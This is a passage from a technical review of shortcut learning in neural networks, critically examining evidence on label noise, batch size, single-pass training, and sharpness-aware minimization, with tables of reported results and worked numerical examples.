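| Synthetic, p = 0 | Easy coordinate randomized | 50.3 | 64.2 |
| Synthetic, p = 0 | Second coordinate randomized | 100 | 91.6 |
| Digit and clothing, p = 0 | Digit randomized | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| Digit and clothing, p = 0 | Clothing randomized | 98.3 | 88.6 |
| Digit and clothing, p = 0.05 | Digit randomized | 93.1 | 81.2 |
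| Digit and clothing, p = 0.05 | Clothing randomized | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| Waterbirds, p = 0 | Aligned images | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Waterbirds, p = 0 | Conflicting images | 38.5 | 44.1 |
| Waterbirds, p = 0.05 | Aligned images | 84.1 | 77.8 |
| Waterbirds, p = 0.05 | Conflicting images | 44.4 | 46.9 |

On the synthetic data, the wrong labels reduced reliance on the easy coordinate. On the stacked images at p = 0, the networks became more sensitive to the clothing, but their accuracy stayed close to chance when the digit was random.

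At p = 0.05, the result goes against the paper's general conclusion. The ordinarily trained networks already relied mostly on the clothing and scored 93.1% with random digits. Networks pretrained on wrong labels scored 81.2%, so they depended more on the digit. This fits Vashisht and colleagues' claim that label noise leads networks to use more diverse features, but here the added feature was the shortcut.

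On Waterbirds, the networks did better on conflicting images and worse on aligned ones. The unweighted average of the two accuracies fell slightly, from about 62% to 61% at p = 0 and from about 64% to 62% at p = 0.05. The networks relied less on the background but don't seem to have become better at recognizing birds.

We can learn little about gradient noise from these results, because the wrong labels were fixed and the networks could memorize them. The theories of label noise assume fresh errors at each step. Vashisht and colleagues suggest that a network stays trapped near the complicated solution it needed to fit the wrong labels. If so, the benefit comes from where the second stage of training starts rather than from noise during it.

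### Comparisons of batch sizes

Barsbey and colleagues found that smaller batches helped about as much as larger learning rates on their planted datasets. Results on other datasets are less consistent. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training for worst-group accuracy on four common benchmarks, trying 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size on each and running every combination five times. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the shortcut, and CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, with mentions of identity groups as the shortcut. These were the best settings:

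| Dataset | Batch sizes tried | Best batch size | Best η | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2–128 | 128 | 0.0001 | 79.7 |
| Waterbirds | 2–128 | 4 | 0.0001 | 85.5 |
| MultiNLI | 2–32 | 2 | 0.0001 | 67.6 |
| CivilComments | 2–32 | 4 | 0.0001 | 61.3 |

Small batches did better on three of the four datasets, but on CelebA all five of the best runs used the largest batch available. The CelebA result would be surprising if batch noise reliably weakened shortcuts. But those runs also used much stronger weight decay than the best runs on the other datasets, and a random search doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting.

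At the same η, smaller batches also give the network more training per pass, because it takes more steps. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so one pass takes about 1,200 steps with batches of 4 and fewer than 40 with batches of 128. The Waterbirds result could come from this extra training rather than the noise, although training for up to 360 passes makes this less likely.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) compares full-batch training with batches of 128 on coloured digits. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy. The researchers then examined how the output for each image depended on the weights. These patterns separated the images by colour but not by digit after full-batch training, and by digit but not by colour after small-batch training.

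The researchers conclude that noise reduces shortcut bias, citing test accuracies of 98.06% for small batches and 97.10% for the full batch. But the test images had the same link between colour and digit as the training images, so a network could score well by using colour. The patterns are better evidence, though they come closer to measuring what the network encodes than what it relies on. Randomly recolouring the test images would have shown whether noise reduced the network's reliance on colour.

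Small batches could also make shortcuts worse, because an irrelevant detail in a small sample can match the label by chance and the network may learn from the coincidence. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) makes this argument about private content inserted into the images used to fine-tune a vision-language model. The paper compares gradients computed with and without the inserted content. On one dataset, their cosine similarity was 78.4% for single examples and 84.6% for batches of eight, and it also rose with batch size on the other four datasets.

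The inserted content clearly changes small-batch gradients more. But averaging over a larger batch dilutes any example-specific disturbance, so the similarity would probably rise with batch size even if the model learned nothing from the coincidences. Chance matches also differ from batch to batch and tend to cancel out, whereas a planted shortcut pushes the gradient in the same direction in most batches. The argument applies more to memorizing individual examples than to the shortcuts in the other experiments.

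### Training on each example only once

Almost all the evidence that noise helps comes from training that passes over the same data many times. Vyas and colleagues compared this with training that uses each example only once, as is common for large language models. They trained the language model GPT-2-small on web text and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of over five million CIFAR-like images. They also trained an image network on ImageNet for ten passes with data augmentation, to approximate single-pass training.

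With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then stopped improving, and small batches ended up better. When Vyas and colleagues compared runs on fresh data at the same number of steps, large batches were better throughout. Small batches still used less compute, but the gradient noise itself brought no benefit.

Vyas and colleagues then switched networks from small to large batches partway through training. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a network trained with large batches from the start, though on the language data the curve was shifted in time. At equal loss, the predictions of a switched network and a large-batch network differed about as much as those of two large-batch networks with different random starts. Noise had apparently slowed training without leading to a different solution.

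If this carries over to shortcuts, small batches would not reduce reliance on them in single-pass training. A plausible reason it might carry over is that memorizing a conflicting example helps only if the same example comes back. With fresh data, the network gains nothing from the private inputs in the example above, so noise that works by making memorization harder would have no memorization to prevent. This would also fit the difference that Qiu and colleagues found between fresh examples and a fixed dataset.

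But Vyas and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut, and they measured how much predictions differ by averaging over ordinary test data. If 1% of the test examples were conflicting, and two networks gave opposite, fully confident answers on those and identical answers on the rest, their average distance would be only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

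## SAM and how well easy and hard features are represented

Theories of gradient noise mostly predict that it leaves a network with fewer features. Springer and colleagues argue that SAM does nearly the opposite, leading a network to represent a hard feature well even when an easy one already predicts every label. However, their evidence is about how well the network encodes features, not how much it relies on them. Also, on two of their four datasets, the "hard" feature is the one that most researchers treat as the shortcut.

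### Probing errors under SGD and SAM

In each dataset, two annotated features are correlated in the training images. In CelebA, the label is again hair colour and the correlated feature is gender. In Waterbirds, the label is again bird type and the correlated feature is background. CIFAR-MNIST is a version of Shah and colleagues' stacked images, with p = 0 and an airplane or a car in the photograph. FMNIST-MNIST stacks a digit on a picture of clothing from one of five classes.

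For CelebA and Waterbirds, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. For the stacked images, they trained a small network from scratch. (The main text calls it a fully connected network, but the appendix lists three convolutional layers.)

They tuned the learning rate η for both optimizers and the radius ρ for SAM. On CelebA and Waterbirds they tried four learning rates and four non-zero radii, which gave 16 settings for SAM and four for SGD. On the stacked images they tried three learning rates and six radii, which gave 18 settings for SAM and three for SGD. They picked the best setting on a validation set but did not say which score they used. They ran each experiment with four random seeds, and the table gives the means and standard deviations.

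| Dataset | Feature | Name in the paper | Probing error, SGD (%) | Probing error, SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Easy | 10.9 ± 1.15 | 8.7 ± 0.51 |
| CelebA | Gender | Hard | 20.9 ± 0.93 | 15.1 ± 1.10 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | Easy | 11.7 ± 2.28 | 7.8 ± 0.50 |
| Waterbirds | Background | Hard | 21.8 ± 0.99 | 19.7 ± 2.00 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | Easy | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.03 |
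| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph | Hard | 12.7 ± 1.05 | 10.2 ± 0.51 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit | Easy | 5.8 ± 4.15 | 0.3 ± 0.10 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing | Hard | 11.6 ± 1.93 | 10.5 ± 0.36 |

Networks trained with SAM encoded the hard feature better on all four datasets, and the easy feature better or equally well. The evidence of improvement on the hard feature is strong on CelebA, where the difference is about eight standard errors, and fairly strong on CIFAR-MNIST, where it is about four. The difference is only about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one on FMNIST-MNIST, and the spreads overlap on both.

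SAM did not always narrow the gap between the two features, although the paper's title refers to balanced learning. The gap fell from 10.0 to 6.4 points on CelebA and from 12.6 to 10.1 on CIFAR-MNIST. It grew from 10.1 to 11.9 points on Waterbirds and from 5.8 to 10.2 on FMNIST-MNIST, because SAM improved the easy feature more than the hard one. The FMNIST-MNIST gap is uncertain because the digit's probing error under SGD varied widely between seeds. The table is better evidence that SAM improves representations in general than that it balances them. SAM also had slightly lower error on ordinary test data, for example 4.3% against 4.7% on CelebA.

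The names "easy" and "hard" can also be misleading. Springer and colleagues call a feature easy if it has the lower probing error of the two under SGD. On CelebA and Waterbirds, that feature is the label. A network trained to predict hair colour will naturally encode hair colour better than gender, whichever is simpler to learn. The usual account of Waterbirds instead treats the background as the easier feature and says networks rely on it for that reason.

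Pretraining could also explain the results on those two datasets. A network trained on ImageNet probably encodes backgrounds, and much about people, before fine-tuning begins. SGD may then erase more of this information than SAM does, in which case SAM preserves the second feature without learning it any better. The pretrained network's probing error before fine-tuning would help test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it. The explanation doesn't apply to CIFAR-MNIST, where the network starts from random weights and the hard feature improved by 2.5 points.

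### A line and a spiral

Springer and colleagues built a task with four input coordinates to find out how SAM could improve a feature that the network doesn't need. The first two coordinates place a point on a straight line, with the two classes on opposite sides of the origin. The other two place it on a spiral with one arm for each class. Either feature predicts the label perfectly, so p is again zero. Winding the spiral more tightly makes it harder to learn.

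The network keeps the two features apart by design. A small network F first processes the line coordinates with the spiral coordinates set to zero, and then the spiral coordinates with the line coordinates set to zero. Each pass gives one number, and two output weights combine them:

$$f(x) = v_{\text{line}}\,F_{\text{line}}(x) + v_{\text{spiral}}\,F_{\text{spiral}}(x)$$

The sign of $F_{\text{spiral}}$ shows directly whether the network can tell the arms apart, so measuring the probing error doesn't require a separate classifier.

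They also simplified SAM to last-layer SAM, in which the uphill move changes only the two output weights, while the descent step still updates all the weights. They trained on 300 points with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of five.

SGD and last-layer SAM both classified the data perfectly. SGD learned the line but represented the spiral poorly. With SAM, the spiral's probing error fell as ρ increased. SAM also reduced this error when the researchers added several kinds of noise to the features. It helped across a wide range of batch sizes, but less when batches were very large.

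### How SAM changes each example's weight and each feature's learning rate

The explanation starts from the gradient for a single example. With label y = ±1, the logistic loss and φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as before, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i = -\,y_i\,\lambda_i\,\big(v_{\text{line}}\nabla_\theta F_{\text{line}}(x_i)+v_{\text{spiral}}\nabla_\theta F_{\text{spiral}}(x_i)\big), \qquad \lambda_i=\phi\big(-y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

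where θ stands for the weights inside F. The factor λ is the example's weight in the update. It is close to 0 when the network is confidently right and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong. The bracket combines the directions in which the two features would change, and the output weights set how fast each one learns.

SAM computes the same expression at the perturbed output weights. In last-layer SAM these are

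$$\tilde v_j = v_j-\rho\,\frac{m_j}{\|m\|},\qquad m_j=\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,y_i\,F_j(x_i)$$

The sum $m_j$ is large if feature j strongly supports the right labels on the examples that still have weight. It is large for the line, which the network learns quickly, and small for the spiral, because correct and incorrect answers partly cancel. The uphill move follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it mostly reduces the output weight on the line.

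Suppose a batch has three examples, both output weights equal 1, and ρ = 0.5. The network fits example A using both features, B using only the line, and C only weakly, using both. SAM's perturbation then lowers the output weights to about 0.51 for the line and 0.89 for the spiral.

| Example | Line's support for the label | Spiral's support for the label | λ under SGD | Share of total | λ under SAM | Share of total |
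|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.007 | 4% | 0.050 | 10% |
| B | 4 | −1 | 0.047 | 27% | 0.238 | 49% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.119 | 69% | 0.198 | 41% |

Example B matters most for learning the spiral, because the network still gets the spiral wrong on it. SGD gives it little weight, since the network already classifies it correctly using the line. Under SAM, its share of the weight rises from 27% to 49%, and the weights are more even overall. Springer and colleagues call this the importance-weighting effect and compare it to methods that deliberately give more weight to examples from small groups.

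The second effect, the learning-rate effect, acts on the bracket. SAM multiplies the line's gradient by 0.51 and the spiral's by 0.89, so the network learns the spiral faster relative to the line. It doesn't necessarily learn the line more slowly than under SGD, because the example weights have also grown. Summed over the three examples, the push on the line rises by a factor of 1.4 and the push on the spiral by a factor of 2.5.

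Springer and colleagues say that SAM raises the effective learning rate of the hard feature and lowers that of the easy one. According to the formula, a positive output weight on the spiral, the hard feature, can increase only if the spiral points to the wrong labels in that batch, after weighting by λ. In other batches, SAM reduces both features' weights, but the spiral's by less. In both cases, the spiral gains relative to the easy feature.

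For a batch with one example, the paper derives the first effect in closed form. With the exponential loss, which is close to the logistic loss on correctly classified examples, a small uphill move multiplies the example's weight by

$$\frac{\tilde\lambda}{\lambda}\approx e^{\rho\,\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

In last-layer SAM, the norm in the exponent is the length of the example's representation. Example A has length 4.1, so its weight grows about eightfold when ρ is 0.5, while C has length 1.4 and its weight doubles. Examples that the network fits confidently tend to have long representations and tiny weights, so SAM evens out the weights. But A and B have the same length, so this formula can't explain a preference for B over A. In the table, the share B gains comes from C, whose correct answer depends less on the line.

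For deep linear networks, the exponent also includes the length of the representation at every earlier layer. With ReLU units, each layer's contribution depends on the input in a way that is hard to interpret, so the theory is only a rough guide to the networks in the probing experiments.

In the spiral task, the measured weights matched the prediction. SAM spread weight more evenly over the examples, giving more to those that the spiral fit poorly and less to those that the line fit poorly. Springer and colleagues saw the same pattern throughout training on CelebA and Waterbirds with ordinary SAM, using linear probes to estimate each feature's contribution. They couldn't check the learning-rate effect on these datasets because ordinary SAM perturbs every layer, and measuring the effect would require knowing how each layer represents each feature.

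To test whether the two effects cause the improvement, they added each one to SGD separately. One version used fixed output weights, 1 for the line and a chosen value for the spiral, only when computing λ. Another used them only in the bracket. Each version lowered the spiral's probing error by a similar amount, and a version with both changes did as well as last-layer SAM when the ratio of the weights matched. Together, the two effects appear to account for the whole benefit in this task.

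### Better encoding and the same reliance

Springer and colleagues explain in an appendix that they measure how well a representation captures a feature, regardless of how much the classifier relies on it. Their experiments therefore don't show that a network trained with SAM depends less on the easy feature. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan made a stronger claim in the workshop version, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Diversity*, where they wrote that SAM learns representations that "rely on more diverse features". The probing errors in the later paper can't establish that claim.

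In the spiral task, the ratio of the actual output weights stayed nearly constant as ρ increased. SAM changes the weights it uses to compute the gradient, but the trained network's last layer favours the line about as much as before. Reliance could still change if F produced larger numbers for the spiral, but it need not change just because the spiral's probing error falls. For example, if the line always contributes 4 and the spiral always contributes 1, the network follows the line whenever the two belong to different classes, whether the spiral's probing error is 40% or 5%.

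The paper doesn't report that test, though it would be easy to run by combining a line from one class with a spiral from the other.

The task has no conflicting examples (p = 0), so SAM's effect on encoding does not depend on them, whereas Barsbey and colleagues' explanation for large learning rates does. SAM moves weight towards examples where the hard feature is wrong, and these exist even if the shortcut is never wrong.

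The formulas give quite a different result when the batch contains conflicting examples. If we add a fourth example to the three above, on which the line contributes −4 and the spiral 1, the network gets it badly wrong, so its λ is 0.95 and it dominates the batch. Strengthening the line is now the quickest way to raise the loss, so SAM's perturbation changes the output weights to 1.48 for the line and 0.86 for the spiral. Compared with SGD, this example's push against the line is about 54% larger and its push towards the spiral about 11% smaller. SAM would correct the shortcut harder while learning the core feature slightly more slowly. Springer and colleagues didn't analyse this case, so their mechanism alone doesn't predict how SAM affects balanced accuracy on data with conflicting examples.

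On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "hard" features that SAM helps the network represent better are the shortcuts, gender and background. A network that represents gender more accurately is no less likely to use it to guess hair colour. If anything, the shortcut becomes more useful to the last layer. SAM also improved the representation of the core feature on both datasets, and we can't tell from the probing errors which improvement affected the predictions more.

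### When the last layer is retrained

Better encoding clearly helps if someone retrains the last layer on balanced data, as Qiu and colleagues did in their synthetic task. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group (combination of label and shortcut value).

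Springer and colleagues' probe for the core feature does the same thing, so its error is the balanced test error after last-layer retraining. For this purpose the relevant rows in the table of probing errors are hair colour, bird type, photograph and clothing:

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy after retraining, SGD (%) | Balanced accuracy after retraining, SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.1 | 91.3 |
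| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 88.4 | 89.5 |

The gains are between 1.1 and 3.9 points. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they come from the feature the paper calls easy, and the 5.8-point improvement on gender does not contribute to them. That improvement would help someone who wanted to reuse the network to recognize gender, which is closer to the transfer-learning question that Springer and colleagues set out to answer.

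The benefit of last-layer retraining depends mostly on how balanced the held-out data are. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain earlier reports that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority group size from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining greatly improved worst-group accuracy only if the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the accuracy of the retrained networks also had a correlation above 0.9 with that of networks trained in one stage at the same ratio.

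Hill and colleagues had started with the idea that retraining helps because gradient descent on the new layer approaches the max-margin solution. They found that the layer had still not reached that solution after ten times the usual number of steps. This also matters for Puli and colleagues' margin explanation, because training of ordinary length may end far from the solution their theory describes.

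Someone who doesn't know the groups can still improve the balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods that Hill and colleagues examine, weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct class. Suppose 5% of the held-out examples are conflicting, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on conflicting examples and 0.95 on aligned ones. With γ = 3.5, each conflicting example counts about 20 times as much as an aligned one, so the two kinds have about the same total weight. Reweighting can't work if the held-out data contain no conflicting examples, and the better encoding of the core feature then stays largely unused.

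Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested balanced retraining on medical and other data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to shortcuts. One possible reason is that the frozen layers mix the core and shortcut features, so a linear layer can't use one without picking up some of the other. A lower probing error for the core feature suggests less mixing, which is a reason to expect SAM and retraining to work well together.

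### Transfer to new kinds of images

Springer and colleagues also tested transfer on three image collections from DomainBed, a benchmark in which the same classes appear in different styles or come from different sources. They trained on all the domains except one, froze the representation, and fitted a linear classifier on training images from the remaining domain. These are the classifier's accuracies on test images from that domain:

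| Collection | New domain | SGD (%) | SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Art | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| OfficeHome | Clip art | 71.6 | 74.5 |
| OfficeHome | Product | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| OfficeHome | Real world | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| PACS | Art | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| PACS | Cartoon | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| PACS | Photo | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| PACS | Sketch | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 73.6 | 74.8 |
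| VLCS | SUN09 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| VLCS | VOC2007 | 81.2 | 83.0 |

SAM did better in all twelve cases, by 1.5 points on average. The paper gives no spreads for these results, so the smallest differences mean little on their own, and SAM's results were again picked from more settings (nine against three). Still, random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain twelve results in the same direction.

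This experiment is less directly connected to shortcuts than the others. Nobody annotated the features in these images, so it's unclear whether SAM helped by encoding hard features or by improving the representation in some other way. The classifier also learned from labelled images of the new domain, which the usual DomainBed test doesn't allow. The scores therefore show how useful the representation is after the classifier is refitted, not how the original network would have performed on sketches or clip art.

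### Evidence that SAM simplifies representations

Other researchers describe SAM's effect on representations in nearly opposite terms. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* that SAM reduces the rank of a network's features, roughly the number of independent directions in which its representations vary. They saw this in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

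However, a low-rank representation can still encode two features well. Two yes-or-no features need only two directions, so a network can drop dozens of others without losing either feature. Some of the directions SAM removes may be ones the network would have used to memorize single examples. The low-rank finding would contradict Springer and colleagues only if SAM removed the direction of the hard feature.

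Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, go further and conclude that SAM strengthens simplicity bias. They study which minima an optimizer can stay near. The curvature limit of 2/η still applies, but SAM behaves roughly as if a curvature of h were

$$h+\frac{\rho}{\alpha}h^2$$

where α is a constant that stands in for the size of the gradient. If η is 0.1 and ρ/α is 0.05, the highest curvature at which the optimizer can settle drops from 20 to about 12. Random changes to the weights of the same kind don't move this boundary in their analysis, so the uphill direction of SAM's move is what matters.

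In small-batch training, stability also depends on coherence, the degree to which different examples produce curvature in the same directions. A network that memorizes each example with a separate neuron has no shared directions, so its minimum is less stable. Solutions that reuse a few features for many examples are more stable, and Chang and Khanna argue that SAM increases this advantage.

Their measurements support this only weakly. In a two-layer network, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variation in the features was about 6.2 under SGD and 5.6 under SAM with the largest radius, and the smallest radius made no real difference. Measured coherence fell from 134 to 66, although in theory SAM favours coherent solutions.

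Simplicity also means something different in their task. The label is the product of the first two input entries, so the simplest solution uses only those two, while a more complex one also uses irrelevant entries. No easy feature competes with a harder one, so favouring the simpler solution here means favouring the core feature over noise and memorization. Their analysis also covers only the neighbourhood of minima that already fit the data, whereas the two effects that Springer and colleagues identified act while the network is still learning its features.

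## What has been proved about how evenly SAM learns features

Springer and colleagues derived their two effects from single gradient steps. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, prove that throughout an early phase of training, the gap between an easy feature and a hard one is smaller under SAM than under gradient descent.

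### A fast feature and a slow one

Each input in their model consists of three patches. One always contains the slow feature, a fixed pattern of strength β_s whose sign gives the label. The second contains the fast feature in a share α of the examples and is empty in the rest. The fast feature also has the label's sign, but its strength β_f is larger. The third patch is random noise. The fast feature never has the wrong sign, so the conflict rate is zero, but the network needs the slow feature to classify the examples without the fast one.

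The network compares each patch x⁽ᵖ⁾ with several filters w_j and adds up the cubes of the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_j\sum_p \big(w_j\cdot x^{(p)}\big)^3$$

A filter's alignment with a feature measures how strongly it responds to that feature's pattern. Let a_f and a_s be its alignments with the fast and slow features. Early in training, one step of gradient descent raises them by about

$$\Delta a_f \approx 3\eta\lambda\,\alpha\beta_f^3\,a_f^2, \qquad \Delta a_s \approx 3\eta\lambda\,\beta_s^3\,a_s^2$$

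where λ is again an example's weight in the update, about one half at the start. Because growth depends on the square of the alignment, a feature with an early lead pulls away. SAM follows the same formulas, except that it squares the alignments it finds after the uphill move. That move lowers both alignments, and it lowers the fast one more.

The theorem requires αβ_f³ to exceed β_s³, and both the learning rate η and the radius ρ to be small. Writing S for the largest alignment of any filter under SAM and G for the same quantity under gradient descent, it states that

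$$S_f - S_s < G_f - G_s$$

at every step of the early phase. The phase ends when the fast alignment reaches about 1/β_f, where a single filter adds about 1 to the output.

The proof also assumes that every filter starts with alignments of at least ρ, and that the fast feature starts ahead by at least ρ. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a few training steps would achieve this. That seems right for filters with positive alignments, but under the formulas above a negative alignment only moves slowly towards zero, and random initialization makes about half of them negative. The proof gives growth only up to constants and logarithmic factors, and it treats those factors as equal when comparing the two optimizers.

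### A worked step

Suppose the fast feature has strength 2 and appears in every example, while the slow feature has strength 1. A single filter has an alignment of 0.1 with each feature, and ρ = 0.02. The gradient's component along the fast feature is 8 times as large as its component along the slow one, so nearly all of the uphill move is along the fast feature. The table omits the common factor 3ηλ.

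| | Fast alignment used | Slow alignment used | Fast growth | Slow growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.0100 | 8.0 |
| SAM | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.051 | 0.0095 | 5.4 |

SAM makes the two features grow more evenly because it slows the fast one more. It reduces the fast feature's growth by 36% and the slow feature's by 5%.

Equal alignments don't satisfy the assumption that the fast feature starts ahead. If the fast feature's alignment starts at 0.12 instead, SAM lowers the ratio from 11.5 to 8.3. The number of filters matters more, because SAM's uphill move is split among them. With 40 filters, all with alignments of 0.1, each moves less than a sixth as far as a single filter would, and SAM lowers the ratio only from 8 to 7.6. The effect gets stronger again once one filter grows faster than the others and dominates the gradient.

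### Slower learning and more even learning

The theorem compares the two optimizers after equal numbers of steps. The proof shows that neither alignment is ever higher under SAM than under gradient descent during the early phase, so SAM takes longer to learn even the fast feature. A smaller gap between the alignments under SAM could therefore just mean that SAM has made less progress in training.

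We can separate the two by following the worked example with very small steps. If λ stays constant, as the proof roughly assumes for this phase, the alignments develop as follows:

| | Fast alignment | Slow alignment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, when the fast alignment reaches 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.389 |
| SAM, after the same number of steps | 0.24 | 0.111 | 0.13 |
| SAM, when the fast alignment reaches 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.385 |
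| Gradient descent at half the learning rate, after the same number of steps | 0.17 | 0.105 | 0.06 |

After the same number of steps, the gap between the fast and slow features is a third as large under SAM as under plain gradient descent. But SAM takes about 30% more steps to make the same progress on the fast feature, and when the two methods are compared at equal progress, their gaps are almost the same. Halving the learning rate η in plain gradient descent satisfies the theorem's inequality by a wider margin than SAM does, but it doesn't make learning any more even.

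Another result in the same paper is better evidence that SAM learns features more evenly. At any given weights in the early phase, SAM's gradient points more toward the slow feature than the ordinary gradient does. Lowering the learning rate can't have this effect, because it leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. In the worked example, the slow feature grows about a third more under SAM by the time the network has learned the fast one (0.015 instead of 0.011). But it has still barely moved from its start, and the general theorem also implies that the slow alignment at the end of the phase is of the same order as at initialization under both optimizers. Springer and colleagues found lower probing errors in fully trained networks, so this result can't explain them by itself.

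On whether SAM avoids the fast feature or unlearns it, the theorem supports only the claim that SAM learns it more slowly. The model couldn't show unlearning, because the fast feature in each example either agrees with the label or is absent. Every term in the formula for the growth of the network's alignment with that feature is therefore positive, and the alignment never falls under either optimizer. Nguyen and colleagues don't present this as a result about shortcuts. In their setting the fast feature remains valid at test time, and they state that SAM still has a simplicity bias.

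Conflicting examples would change little at first. While all examples have about equal weight, a conflict rate of p multiplies the fast feature's growth by 1 − 2p, so p = 0.05 acts like α = 0.9. Once the network relies on the fast feature, the conflicting examples would gain weight and counteract the feature's growth. The theorem covers only the part of training before this effect becomes large.

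### The toy experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theorem on 10,000 training examples drawn from their model, with β_f = 1, β_s = 0.2 and α = 0.9. They trained a network with 40 filters for 600 steps, using η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02. Under gradient descent, the fast alignment began to rise sharply around step 250. Under SAM, it did so around step 450, and the gap between the two features was much smaller.

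Much of that is again delay. But from about step 500, the slow feature contributed more under SAM than under gradient descent, while the fast feature still contributed less. Slower training alone wouldn't make the slow feature contribute more after the same number of steps. A likely cause is that gradient descent had by then fitted the nine in ten examples that contain the fast feature, so they no longer did much to strengthen the slow one. Under SAM, those examples kept their weight for about 200 more steps. SAM slows the slow feature less than the fast one, so the slow feature can grow during those extra steps.

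The features behaved similarly with β_s = 0.4, and test accuracy was higher under both optimizers. In another run, both features had strength 1 and appeared in every example, a case just outside the theorem's conditions. The gap was still smaller under SAM, by 0.2 to 0.3 from step 250 onward. The experiments therefore suggest a larger benefit than the theorem proves, and it appears mostly after the phase the theorem covers.

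### Networks that learn weak features first

Moon, Si and Yun (2026) prove in *Minor First, Major Last* that SAM can temporarily reverse the order in which a network learns features. They study diagonal linear networks, which Pesme and colleagues used for their theory of batch noise. In these networks, each input's coefficient is a single trained weight at depth 1 and the product of two weights, one from each layer, at depth 2.

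Most of Moon and colleagues' analysis uses a single training example with label +1 and input values 0 < μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μ_d. Any one of these features is enough to classify the example. A feature is easy if its value is large. They call the feature with the largest value major and those with small values minor. With two layers, gradient descent always ends up relying on the major feature.

At depth 1, SAM doesn't change where training ends. On the single example, it follows the same path as gradient descent, because SAM's uphill step changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. On almost any dataset that a linear classifier can separate, both methods reach the max-margin solution. SAM can change the balance between features only if a feature's growth depends on its own weight, so that lowering the weight slows the growth. A second layer creates this dependence, as do the cubes in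 the model of Nguyen and colleagues.

At depth 2, with both weights for each feature starting at the same value w₀, the coefficient of feature j grows under standard SAM at the rate

$$r_j = 2\mu_j\Big(1-\frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\Big), \qquad n=\sqrt{2\sum_i \mu_i^2 w_i^2}$$

where w_i is the current weight for feature i. (The rates refer to a rescaled time that is the same for all features, so they can be compared with each other but not read as real training speeds.) For gradient descent the bracket is 1. Under SAM it is smaller for stronger features, and it can be negative. The rate is highest for features with a value near n/(2ρ), and n grows during successful training, so the fastest-growing feature changes from a weak one to a strong one.

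One of their examples has five features with values from 4 to 8, ρ = 1 and w₀ = 0.4. The formula gives these growth rates:

| Feature value | Gradient descent | SAM at the start | SAM after n has grown fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 16 | −0.4 | 12.7 |

At the start, the weakest feature grows fastest and the strongest one shrinks. In the simulation, each of the five features in turn had the largest coefficient, from weakest to strongest. Moon and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the factor by which a weaker feature comes to exceed the major one. They report that this bound is often above ten, but for the example in the table it is only about 1.5.

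The outcome depends on how large the starting weights are relative to ρ. In this example, if w₀ is below about 0.21, all the coefficients shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. If w₀ is above about 0.77, the major feature grows fastest from the beginning. The reversal happens between these values, starting at a threshold that is below 0.35 according to the theory.

These perturbations are very large. At w₀ = 0.77, the uphill move is about 41% as long as the vector of all the weights, and the proportion is larger for smaller w₀. When a network has many features and most of them are weak, a much smaller move can produce the reversal, so it remains possible in large networks. The difference in perturbation size explains why the two papers disagree about which feature comes first. Nguyen and colleagues assume a small ρ, for which the major feature leads throughout. In that case, shown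 in the last column of the table, the strongest feature grows 1.8 times as fast as the weakest, compared with twice as fast under gradient descent, so SAM makes growth slightly more even and keeps the usual order.

### Where training ends

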